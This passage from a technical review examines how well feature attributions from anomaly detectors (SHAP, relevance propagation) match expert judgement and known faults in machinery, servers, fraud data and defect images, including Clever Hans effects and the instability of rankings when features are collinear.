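The two scores of 0.90 in the table mean different things. The best detector for each case scored 0.90 using only the current data, while xStream reached 0.90 only when its ranking was adjusted for what engineers had flagged elsewhere. Navarro and colleagues present it as an advantage that past flags compensate for weak detection, but this also means that good agreement can hide a weak detector. The unadjusted ranking is therefore the better test of how well a detector matches an expert's judgement. Neither paper ranks the indicators by past flags alone, which would be a useful control.

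In live use, the adjusted ranking and the engineers' judgements would become even less independent. Engineers who read the list from the top are more likely to check the first indicators, and perhaps to flag them, which would raise those indicators in the ranking again next time. The tests used old reports, so they could not show this effect.

### Machines with known faults

Researchers who know where a fault is don't need an expert's opinion to check a detector's feature ranking. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Brito, Susto and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with rotating machinery, where mechanical theory links particular faults to particular vibration frequencies. For example, a damaged outer ring in a ball bearing produces a knock each time a ball passes over the damage.

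Researchers tested ten detectors and a combination of all ten. When a detector raised an alarm, they ranked the detector's input features with SHAP and removed general measures of vibration, which show that something is wrong but not what. They took the highest-ranked remaining feature as the diagnosis. No engineer ranked the features, but engineering knowledge was used to choose them.

The first test used 984 recordings from a bearing that ran until its outer ring failed. Its three specific features were the frequencies that indicate damage to the outer ring, the inner ring and the balls. The second test used 936 recordings from a two-stage gearbox in which a gear was either healthy or had one of eight kinds or degrees of damage. It had four specific features for the first stage and two for the second, and a diagnosis counted as correct if the top-ranked feature belonged to the damaged stage.

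The table shows four of the detectors. Detection is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well the scores separate faulty from healthy recordings across all alarm thresholds. Diagnosis is the percentage of detected faults for which the top-ranked feature was correct. The last row gives the values expected from random scores and random rankings.

| Detector | Bearing: detection | Bearing: diagnosis | Gearbox: detection | Gearbox: diagnosis |
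|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.99 | 86.1 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 99.9 | 82.2 | 99.99 | 58.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.5 | 39.5 | 99.97 | 96.5 |
| Cluster-based local outlier factor | 93.6 | 5.0 | 99.95 | 93.4 |
| Chance | 51 | 33 | 97 | 67 |

The cluster-based detector separated damaged from healthy bearings well, but its top feature usually pointed to the balls instead of the outer ring and identified the damaged part only 5% of the time. The minimum covariance determinant, which measures distance from the densest part of the data, detected gearbox faults almost perfectly but placed them in the right stage less often than a random ranking would.

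These results don't show whether the detectors relied on the wrong frequencies or SHAP misrepresented which frequencies they used. The minimum covariance determinant uses a Mahalanobis distance, which is hard to divide among correlated readings, as the two-sensor example showed. Detection results can't settle the question either, since all four detectors did well.

The gearbox test is weaker than it looks. Faults made up 97% of the test recordings, so a detector that labelled every recording faulty would have achieved an F1 score of 98.5%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught.) All the damage was in the first stage, so a program that always answered "first stage" would have scored 100% on diagnosis. The test can't show whether any detector would have recognised a fault in the second stage.

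A third test, on a rig with several mechanical faults, shows how easily a flexible standard can produce agreement. The specific features were vibration at one, two, three and four times the rotation speed. An unbalanced shaft should vibrate mainly at the rotation speed, but only three of the 11 detectors ranked this feature first more often than any other. Brito and colleagues suggest that a detector may need to compare vibration at this frequency with vibration at another, and that slight imbalances may barely show in the signal.

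For misaligned shafts, they accepted either two or three times the rotation speed, and every detector passed, but so would half of all random rankings. For loose parts and combined faults, they considered all four features relevant, so no ranking could have failed.

The paper also compares SHAP with Local-DIFFI on the isolation forest, using a measure based on Kendall's correlation. The values were 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46 for the three tests. The paper calls the measure a distance but describes the test with the lowest value as having the least similar rankings, which makes sense only if the values are correlations. In that case, the two methods agreed only weakly to moderately. On the gearbox, SHAP ranked second-stage features first less often than Local-DIFFI did, so some diagnoses depended on the choice of attribution method.

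### Servers and a paper machine

Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, report much higher agreement for server faults. They used public data from a large internet company, which records 38 variables every minute and lists the variables that caused each anomaly. Their detector drops variables that the others largely predict, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from normal data.

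As in HURRA, the ranking does not come from the detector. After an alarm, the team trained two new classifiers, a random forest and a logistic regression, to distinguish the anomaly from normal data, and ranked the variables by their importance to each classifier. If the data set listed seven causes for an anomaly, for example, they checked how many of the top seven variables were among those causes.

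Across five anomalies on one server, 82.1% of the top-ranked variables were labelled causes with the random forest and 79.1% with logistic regression. The table shows the results for each anomaly and how many correct variables a random ordering of all 38 would give on average.

| Anomaly | Labelled causes | Correct, random forest | Correct, logistic regression | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
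| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 31 | 30 | 30 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1.3 |
| All | 67 | 55 | 53 | 34.7 |

More than half of the correct variables come from the second anomaly, for which 31 of the 38 variables count as causes, so almost any list would do well. Without that anomaly, the figures fall to 69% and 64%, but the chance level falls much further, from 52% to 26%. These results are therefore better evidence that the rankings contain useful information.

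However, the five anomalies are not very independent. The same seven variables are labelled as causes in all five, and they are the only labelled causes of the first and last. Someone who knew the labelled causes of one of these two could have got a perfect score on the other without looking at any data. The labels also seem to be based on a broader idea of a cause than the router engineers used. If 31 of 38 measurements count as causes, many of them were probably effects.

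Training a classifier after the alarm can also introduce error. In the server test, the normal examples came from the end of the training data and the anomalies from the later test data. Any variable that had drifted in between would help the classifier tell them apart, even if it was unrelated to the fault.

Tonini and colleagues also worked with A.Celli, a manufacturer of paper machinery, on a tissue-paper machine. Here they took the normal examples from the same period as the anomaly, which reduces the problem of drift. They used 119 variables, recorded every second for about 19 hours. The random forest's top five variables were the power of two fans that control humidity, the speed of a drying fan, gas consumption in the dryer, and the power drawn by an electrical panel. The company's experts concluded from these that the machine had overheated while drying the paper.

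None of the 119 variables measured overheating directly. The experts inferred it from the combination, so their reason for calling the period abnormal could not have appeared in any ranking of the features. When the team smoothed the data first, three of the top five variables changed, a top-5 overlap of only 0.4, but the experts still diagnosed overheating. This illustrates how different features can lead to the same diagnosis, but the second diagnosis is weak evidence if the experts already knew the first.

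### Company fraud

Companies rarely publish accounts detailed enough for fraud research. In *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection*, Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues (2022) therefore had people play a business game. Five players at a time ran a simulated manufacturing company for a financial year, buying materials, planning production and selling products to simulated customers. They used the SAP software that real companies use to record purchases, stock and payments, so the game produced realistic business records.

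The researchers designed 12 fraud scenarios with auditing experts. In one, an employee pays a supplier inflated prices in return for a share of the profit. In another, an employee steals goods and records them as scrap. An auditing expert instructed the player who acted as the fraudster, and this player could commit at most two frauds per simulated month. Two groups of players produced two years of normal business and three years that included fraud.

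The second group also recorded some genuine scrap and ran sales with genuine discounts. This was a sensible precaution, because otherwise any scrap booking or discount would have been a sign of fraud, and a detector could have scored well by flagging all of them.

Experts then marked the entries in each fraudulent transaction that pointed to the fraud. Inflated prices show up as an unusual combination of quantity and amount. Other frauds leave missing values because the fraudster manually created an order that the software would normally have generated.

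The experts already knew which transactions were fraudulent and how the fraud worked, and they marked the entries that were anomalous, so their marks differ somewhat from those an auditor would make during a real audit. Marking anomalous entries also brings the marks closer to a detector's measure of what is unusual. The prepared data sets leave out frauds that the accounting table can't reveal, such as an employee ordering goods in the normal way but having them sent to a private address. The address alone would be enough evidence for an auditor, but the table doesn't include it.

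*Towards Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection* (2022), by the Würzburg group, used the data to assess several fraud detectors on both their detection performance and the quality of their SHAP explanations. Detectors that detected fraud well did not always have good explanations, although some did. This matches the results for bearings and gearboxes, where explanations were compared with known mechanical faults instead of experts' marks.

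The group's later comparison of reference values showed that a poor match with the auditors' marks can also come from SHAP's settings, so the accurate detectors with poor explanations weren't necessarily using the wrong features.

### What auditors look for

In *XAI in the Audit Domain*, Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022) worked with auditors to evaluate the results of an autoencoder that looked for unusual entries in company accounts. They concluded that it captured relevant features and offered additional insights. Like the clinicians who reviewed the birth-weight rankings, these auditors judged existing results, so their approval is weaker evidence.

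In a Dutch thesis on auditing, Hamelers instead began by surveying auditors about which features help to detect errors and possible fraud. The features they rated highest were often about the business partner, the other party to the transaction. Hamelers then applied three unsupervised detectors, including an isolation forest. A detector that receives only amounts, dates and account codes can't rank information about the business partner, and surveying auditors first would reveal this gap.

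Asking auditors first also keeps their opinions independent of the detector. But if researchers use those opinions to choose the detector's inputs, only similarity in how the auditors and the detector rank those inputs can count as agreement, as in the delirium study.

### Health insurance

Fraud investigators don't always have their own feature ranking to compare with a detector's. *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data*, a Belgian study from 2025, addresses waste and fraud in health insurance, where labelled examples are expensive because expert investigators have to produce them. The investigators had not known about a trend among general practitioners until they used SHAP rankings to examine care providers that the detector had flagged.

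This discovery would have lowered the detector's score on a measure such as nDCG, because investigators could not have flagged the features behind a trend they didn't know existed. The ranking was useful because it gave them something specific to check. An unusual pattern of claims may still have an innocent explanation, such as a practice with many elderly patients, and investigators have to rule that out from the claims themselves because a SHAP ranking can't.

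## Can the comparison expose a detector that relies on the wrong features?

The bearing and gearbox tests could not show whether the detector or the attribution method caused a mismatch with the known fault. A mismatch is easier to examine in photographs, because anyone can see whether a heatmap covers the crack or the background. In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues used images with known defects to look for detectors that gave correct answers but relied on the wrong features.

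### A score for the mismatch

The experiments used two public image sets. MVTec contains photographs of 15 products and materials, such as bottles, zippers and wood, and comes with an outline of every defect in the test pictures. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, for example by blurring them or adding stripes. Comparing a digit before and after the alteration shows which pixels changed, so the digits need no outlines.

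The team trained a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class network on the normal images. The deep network relied on some supervision. For the photographs, it used features from a network already trained to classify ordinary pictures, and the team adjusted one setting on a validation set that included some anomalies.

Relevance propagation then produced a heatmap for each anomalous image. To compare a heatmap with the marked defect, the team used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all. They defined

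Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy,

where detection accuracy is the AUC and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity, both on a scale from 0 to 100. A high score is meant to identify a detector that passes the usual test by using the wrong parts of the image.

The table shows some of the highest scores for each detector. The last column is the AUC minus the Clever Hans score.

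| Detector | Images | AUC | Clever Hans score | Match with marked defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class network | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class network | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | Wire grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Kernel density estimator | Digits with spatter | 44.5 | 31.0 | 13.5 |

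The highest detection score came from the deep network on toothbrushes. It almost always gave a defective brush a higher anomaly score than a good one, but its heatmaps scored only 20.4 for agreement with the marked defects.

### What the detectors looked at

The heatmaps are easier to interpret than the scores. One wood panel had small holes, but the kernel density estimator's heatmap mostly highlighted the grain. One bottle, photographed from above, had a large area of contamination in the centre, but the autoencoder's heatmap highlighted fine details near the rim. One zipper had come open in the middle, but the deep network's heatmap followed the line where the fabric met the white background.

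Detectors with the same test result can also have very different heatmaps. Ruff and colleagues show this with three detectors that all separated striped digits from normal ones perfectly. The kernel density estimator's heatmap covered the stripes and parts of the digit, while the deep network's mainly covered vertical edges. The autoencoder's heatmap was similar to the kernel density estimator's but had artefacts in the corners of the image. A factory choosing between these detectors on test results alone would have no reason to prefer any of them, although they would probably respond differently to other kinds of anomaly.

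### Problems with the score

The Clever Hans score is the AUC minus the cosine similarity, and these have different chance levels. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50, however many anomalies the test contains, but the chance level of the cosine similarity depends on the size of the defect. If a defect covers 4% of the picture, a heatmap that highlights every pixel equally has a similarity of √0.04, or 20 on the percentage scale. A detector that guesses at random and produces such a heatmap would therefore get a Clever Hans score of 30, although it has no correct output to explain.

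The spattered digits show that this can happen in practice. The kernel density estimator's AUC on them was 44.5, slightly worse than guessing, yet its Clever Hans score for them was its third highest on the digit images. A perfect detector whose heatmaps have a similarity of 50 to the defects also gets the same score as a useless detector whose heatmaps have a similarity of 0. It is safer to report the AUC and the similarity separately, and to look for a Clever Hans only where the AUC is high.

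A heatmap in the right place can also have a low similarity. If a heatmap highlights only a thin line inside the defect, covering 4% of the defect's pixels, its similarity is again 20. We therefore can't tell from the toothbrush result of 20.4 alone whether the network relied on one small part of the real damage or on the whole picture.

The score also assumes that the heatmap is faithful. Kauffmann and colleagues based their procedure on deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through a network by approximating each layer around a chosen reference point. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that the framework can justify any explanation if the reference points are allowed to vary with the layer's input. If the points stay constant for nearby inputs, the result is similar to multiplying each input by the gradient. They also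 cite earlier experiments in which some propagation rules produced the same heatmap even after researchers randomised the network's last layer.

This criticism matters most for the deep one-class network, whose relevance passes through many layers. The kernel density estimator's heatmap is less prone to error because it is little more than the squared differences between the picture and the training pictures. The deep network had the highest Clever Hans scores, so those scores depend on the least certain heatmaps.

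### Why each detector went wrong

Kauffmann and colleagues suggest a different cause for each detector. The kernel density estimator suffers from the large number of pixels. In data with very many features, the distances between cases become similar, so no training picture is much closer than the others. The soft minimum over the training pictures then behaves like an average, and the score is approximately

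s(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

where x̄ is the average training picture. Wood grain runs differently in every panel, so it largely disappears from the average, and the grain of any new panel counts as a deviation.

Grain can easily add more to the score than a defect does. In an invented example where the score is the sum of squared differences from the average, grain that differs by 0.1 in each of 40,000 pixels adds 400. A hole that differs by 1 in each of 100 pixels adds only 100, so the grain supplies 80% of the total.

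But a heatmap full of grain does not mean that the grain helped the detector find the hole. Suppose every panel's grain added exactly 400 to its score and a hole added 100. Panels with a hole would score 500 and sound ones 400, so the detector would separate them perfectly because of the hole. If the grain varied, however, a sound panel with strong grain could score 550, while a smooth panel with a hole could score 300. The heatmap is therefore a good warning that the detector is sensitive to changes in the grain, but weaker evidence about which features helped it pass the test.

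The autoencoder may rebuild an unusual picture as something unlike any real product, so the errors appear in places that have little to do with the defect. In the bottle picture, it could rebuild the large contamination more easily than some normal patterns near the rim.

The deep one-class network's learned features leave out some of the information in the picture. This is useful for classifying photographs, because a dog photographed in poor light should still be classified as a dog, but in anomaly detection the missing information may include the defect. The results for brightened digits fit this explanation. The other two detectors separated them perfectly from normal digits, while the deep network's AUC was 13.7, so it usually scored the brightened digits as more normal than the untouched ones.

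### Is the model or the data at fault?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that detectors rely on the wrong features mainly because of their structure, not the data. They compare the detectors to the horse Clever Hans, which would not have learned arithmetic however many sums it had seen. Their best evidence is that detectors trained on the same normal images went wrong in different ways. This evidence is not conclusive, because the deep network was also trained on other images and the team did not test whether more training images would help.

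In another experiment, the problem clearly came from the data. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a detector with ordinary photographs as the normal class and horse pictures as labelled anomalies. These were the pictures in which Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the source tag. The heatmaps should have highlighted the horses, but some highlighted the tag in the lower left corner. Others highlighted bars and fences, because many of the horses were jumping or standing in enclosures.

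These heatmaps are easier to trust than those from relevance propagation. The network's output is a coarse heatmap, and the anomaly score is the sum of its cells. Each cell depends on a limited area of the picture, so dividing the score among areas doesn't require a separate attribution method, which could misrepresent the division. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, and the paper doesn't report how often the tag contributed more to the score than the horse did.

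The labelled anomalies largely explain the difference between the two studies. The horse detector learned which features separated horse pictures from others, and the tag was one of them. A detector trained only on normal pictures can't learn that a tag is associated with anomalies. It can still include irrelevant features in its score, as the kernel density estimator did with the grain, and these may happen to correlate with the defects in the test set.

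Ruff and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with the 2020 study, think this happened with the wood. They conclude that the high AUC must be due to a spurious correlation in the test set between the grain and the defects. To reduce the detector's response to the vertical grain, they changed its distance measure in a way that acts like a horizontal blur. The AUC fell from 94.7 to 87, which they consider a more realistic estimate.

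We would expect this fall if the grain had helped in the test, although the blur may also have weakened some defects. The average match with the marked defects rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, so the change removed little of the mismatch. On this view, the model's structure let the grain affect the score, and the choice of test pictures made this look like an advantage.

### Combining detectors and training on marked defects

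Because the three detectors had different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. A defect that one detector misses can still raise the average if another detector responds to it.

The deep network alone had a higher AUC than the combination. This is not surprising, because its average AUC over the 15 products was 88, compared with 64 for the kernel density estimator and 63 for the autoencoder. The two weaker detectors each did worse than chance on four products. The combination ranked first only when the team considered the AUC and the Clever Hans score together.

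Part of this advantage may come from how the score is calculated. Because the Clever Hans score starts from the AUC, a detector that becomes five points worse at finding defects improves its Clever Hans score by five points even if its heatmaps stay the same. The combined heatmaps did overlap more often with the real defects but were still far from matching them. The team expected the combination to work better on new anomalies but did not test this.

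Marked defects can also be used to improve a detector. Liznerski and colleagues added one marked example of each type of defect to the training data, which came to three to eight pictures per product. The average AUC of the heatmaps, measured pixel by pixel against the marked defects, rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Outlining so few defects takes little time. But the test covers only types of defect that were in the training data, so better agreement is weak evidence that the detector would find new types.

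### A detector that mostly looked at the defects

A good match at pixel level can also hide a serious problem. The evidence comes from the later study by Kauffmann's group, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which, like a kernel density estimator, scores a picture by its distances to the normal training pictures. They analysed only the five products on which its F1 score was above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

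The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a smaller, noticeable part of the score came from background pixels. To find out what the detector was responding to there, the team divided the score among frequencies as well as pixels. In an image, low frequencies are gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine texture and noise.

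The method converts the picture into frequencies and back again before passing it to the detector. This changes neither the picture nor the score, but relevance propagation can now stop at the frequencies on its way back. The conversion is a discrete cosine transform, which preserves squared distances, so the contributions of all the frequencies add up to the same total as those of all the pixels.

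To illustrate the calculation, suppose a picture has only two pixels, which differ from those of a training picture by 3 and 1. The squared distance is then 9 + 1 = 10. The differences are the sum of a low-frequency part, which is the same for both pixels (2 and 2), and a high-frequency part, which alternates in sign (1 and −1). Multiplying each pixel's difference by each of its two parts gives the contributions to the squared distance.

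| | Low frequency | High frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

An ordinary heatmap shows only the last column. The full table also shows that a fifth of the score comes from the high frequency.

In the real photographs, the defects appeared mainly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies contained the edge of the bottle, the print on the capsule, specks on the pill, the grain of the wood and the individual bristles of the toothbrush. None of these normally indicates a defect, but they all added to the anomaly score.

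### Changing the resizing method

The team then tested whether this reliance mattered, as Pfungst had tested the horse with blinders. The detector works on pictures reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. The original resizing method kept one pixel and ignored its neighbours, which leaves a lot of noise. The new method smoothed neighbouring pixels together, as many image programs do by default. The team trained the detector on pictures resized with the original method and tested it on pictures resized with the new one.

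The detector did worse on the new pictures, even though they were better. Its average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had removed much of the fine detail that added to every picture's score, so many defective items no longer reached the alarm threshold. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the team works, explains in its summary *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that less noise can make a detector treat every item as normal.

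A factory could easily make such a change in a routine software update. It would probably mistake the drop in alarms for better production at least until customers started returning the goods.

The loss varied greatly between products. The F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.67 for wood, where fine grain covers the whole picture, but only from 0.92 to 0.91 for pills. The table gives averages over the five products for several detectors, with and without a blur the team added as a remedy.

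| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | Original resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The first three rows are better evidence for a structural cause than anything in the 2020 study, because the data are the same and only the distance formula changes. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1, while noise changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each. With absolute differences, the noise adds ten times as much to the score as the defect. With squares, they add the same amount, and with fourth powers the noise adds a hundredth as much. The more a detector was exposed to widespread noise, the more it lost when the noise disappeared.

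As in the gearbox test, the F1 scores depend on the proportion of defective items, so the share of missed defects is easier to interpret. The F1 scores also depend on the alarm threshold. The paper doesn't report the AUC after the change, so we can't tell how much of the loss the factory could have recovered by lowering the threshold.

### PatchCore

PatchCore is a much stronger detector. It divides a picture into patches, describes each patch with features from a pretrained network, and finds the most similar patch in a stored set of patches from normal pictures. The patch with the worst match determines the score, so faint noise spread over the whole picture should matter less than it does for D2Neighbors.

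PatchCore still fell from 0.92 to 0.85, but most of the loss came from one product. It dropped from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes and lost between 0.01 and 0.04 on the other four products. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened the thin bent bristles that made a brush defective, so the network's features no longer captured them. If so, PatchCore failed for a different reason than D2Neighbors, because a bent bristle is the right thing to look for. The frequency analysis covered only D2Neighbors, so the evidence that PatchCore relied on irrelevant detail is indirect.

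### Repairing the detectors with a blur

The team fixed this by blurring every picture slightly before it reached the detector, both in training and in use. The blur removed most of the high frequencies, so the resizing method no longer mattered much. With the new resizing, D2Neighbors rose from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore from 0.85 to 0.96. PatchCore also improved on the original pictures, from 0.92 to 0.97, and on toothbrushes it reached 0.98 or higher with both resizing methods.

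In this case, a heatmap led to a practical improvement. The frequency analysis identified what the detector should ignore, and removing it made the detector more reliable. However, the test favoured the blur, because the new resizing method removes the same kind of detail. The team did not test other changes, such as different lighting or a new camera. Blurring would also be a poor choice for a product whose typical defect is a hairline crack, since the crack consists of high frequencies.

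### Testing what the detector depends on

A brief search found no study from 2026 that repeated the resizing experiment or disputed its results. But *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) used the same MVTec photographs to show that a mismatched heatmap can wrongly suggest that a detector relies on the wrong features. Lee studied Clef-flash, a model that receives a picture and a question, such as whether a part has a defect, and gives a probability for each answer. Unlike the detectors above, it was not trained on normal pictures of each product.

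Clef-flash detected defects well, with an average AUC of 0.924. Lee made a heatmap from the model's attention weights, which show how strongly its decision-making part draws on each area of the picture. The heatmap matched the marked defects worse than chance, with a pixel-level AUC of 0.391. By the reasoning behind the Clever Hans score, such good detection with such a poor heatmap would look very suspicious.

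Lee then replaced the defective area of each picture with the same area from a normal one. This reversed the decision for 76.2% of the defects that the model had detected. Replacing a randomly chosen area of the same size elsewhere reversed only 3.4%. The model's decisions did depend on the defects, and the heatmap was misleading. Completely blocking this attention to the picture did not change the AUC, which confirms that the decisions hardly used it.

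A second heatmap, taken from a different part of the same model, matched the marked defects much better (AUC 0.863). But it was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how much the decision changed when Lee replaced each area. Someone who judged the model's reliance on defects by this heatmap would have reached a more accurate conclusion, but largely by luck.

Lee's results don't refute those of Kauffmann and colleagues, who used relevance propagation instead of attention. Lee's results are also limited because the model caught only 44% of the defects at its default threshold, so the 76.2% figure excludes the defects that were hardest for it to detect. Some decisions may also have changed because the inserted area looked out of place, although Lee used several controls to reduce this risk.

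The study does show that a test of whether the highlighted areas affected the score was missing in 2020. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated pictures, requires such a test. It accepts a heatmap as an explanation only if deleting the highlighted areas changes the score more than deleting areas chosen without knowledge of the detector. It chooses those comparison areas using random noise, a blob in the centre and a map of the edges in the picture.

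The edge map would be a particularly useful control for the deep one-class network, whose heatmaps often followed edges. In the zipper picture, a researcher could replace the border of the fabric with the border from a normal zipper and leave the opening as it is. If the anomaly score hardly changed, the heatmap would not reflect what the detector relied on. If the score fell below the alarm threshold, the detector would have been relying on the border, and a factory would have good reason not to trust it to detect other open zippers.

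## When is the feature ranking itself unreliable?

Replacing the zipper's border would show whether one particular detector depends on it. But retraining that detector on the same data could change its feature ranking, even with the same attribution method. This is most likely when two features carry nearly the same information, because a model can then use either of them.

### Why collinear features change places

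Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
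- It is complete if it puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the definition takes the attribution method's numbers as correct.

If retraining can produce one model in which feature j has the larger attribution and another in which feature k does, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to the model in which the lower-ranked feature has the larger attribution.

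The argument depends mainly on the assumption that such a pair of models exists. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Collinearity can produce such a pair because swapping the roles of two features that are interchangeable in the data gives another model that is just as accurate. A training procedure with no preference between the features is equally likely to produce either model.

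Real features are seldom fully interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models (sequences of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) on a breast cancer data set with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and they swapped places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In a consumer loan data set, no correlated pair had an unstable ranking. Two features therefore need to be similarly important as well as highly correlated for their ranking to be unstable, and the paper's claim that "ranking reduces to a coin flip" for collinear pairs is too strong for many real ones.

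The team also trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They counted a data set as unstable if at least one pair of correlated features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. This is more likely when a data set has many features, because there are more pairs to compare. Of the data sets with at least 20 features, 93% were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer. The results don't show how often the top-ranked feature changed.

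Some of the instability in the breast cancer data arose because each retrained model had a different test set. When the team kept the training and test data fixed and varied only the random seed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. Instability also depended on the attribution method. In a separate comparison on the same data, 41% of pairs were unstable with TreeSHAP and 91% with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time.

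All these results concern supervised models.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. A user trains M models, averages each feature's attributions and reports a tie if two averages are too close to separate. To decide this, the user calculates

Z = |average difference| / (s / √M),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two attributions across the models. A value below 1.96 means a tie.

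The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei had average attributions of 0.940 and 0.901, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. With 25 models, Z is 0.15 × √25 = 0.75, so the features count as tied. Ranking one above the other would have been risky, because averages over 25 models still swapped them 29.8% of the time.

The team trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same models and no swaps were possible. The zero swaps at that size therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that averaging had found the true order. With 50 models, Z would be about 1.1, which is still a tie. By the paper's own formula, keeping swaps below 5% for this pair would take about 120 models.

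An average over many models describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, but a hospital that wants to know whether its own detector relies on calibration needs that detector's ranking. Caraker and colleagues recognise both purposes and, for debugging a model already in use, recommend showing its own values next to the average, with a warning about unstable pairs. The warning is still needed if the random seed is fixed, because fixing the seed makes a ranking repeatable only by repeating the same random choices.

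### What carries over to isolation forests

The proof doesn't use labels, so it also applies to anomaly detectors whenever retraining can reverse the ranking of two features. How often this happens probably differs between isolation forests and gradient boosting. Once a boosted model has used the perimeter, little remains for the area to explain, so the feature used first stays ranked higher. An isolation forest picks features at random and grows each tree independently, so being used first gives a feature no such advantage.

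It resembles a random forest in this respect. Caraker and colleagues calculate that the ratio between the attributions of two interchangeable features in a random forest of T trees approaches 1 as T grows, with deviations of order 1/√T. They did not test this on data.

When the ratio between two features' attributions is close to 1, their order can still be arbitrary. Suppose two duplicate sensors receive attributions of 5.02 and 4.98 in one isolation forest, then 4.99 and 5.01 in the next. The attributions barely change, but the sensors swap ranks, and Kendall's correlation would count that swap as much as one between sensors with very different attributions. Adding trees narrows the gap between exact duplicates, but their order remains just as random.

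Extra trees help rank features that differ in importance, and they take little compute. SHAP values for the average path length are averages over trees, so averaging 25 forests of 100 trees gives the same values as growing one forest of 2,500.

*Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, contains incidental evidence about another kind of detector, a neural network. One of its data sets describes patches of forest by ten features of the landscape. In two experiments, the detector's own ranking put elevation first and aspect, the compass direction a slope faces, ninth. In a third, aspect came first and elevation seventh. The detector worked well in all three experiments, with an AUC of at least 0.92.

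The third experiment used a larger share of the normal cases for training and a different set of test anomalies, so this was not a controlled test. Still, a forester who compared their own judgement with the detector's ranking only once could have formed either impression. A controlled test would train a detector 50 times on the same data with different seeds, explain the same cases each time and count how often features swap places in the ranking.

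### A second TSH test

Redundant features can distort a ranking even if nobody retrains the detector. Suppose the hospital's laboratory adds a second TSH assay, which gives the thyroid patient the same reading of 3.0. This adds another 9 to the score, raising it from 32.5 to 41.5. The two assays now contribute 18 together, more than calibration's 16, but calibration still ranks first because the ranking lists each assay separately, at 9.

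An expert regards TSH as one test, so adding the two assays' scores before comparing rankings would be fairer. TSH would then come first, as in the expert's list, but only because the detector counts the same evidence twice, so the match would hardly count in the detector's favour.

A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance avoids the double counting. It treats two almost perfectly correlated readings as one, so the score stays at about 32.5. The attribution method then divides TSH's 9 points equally among the assays because they are identical.

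| | One assay | Two assays, squares added | Two assays, Mahalanobis | Three assays, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Each TSH assay | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| All TSH assays | 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
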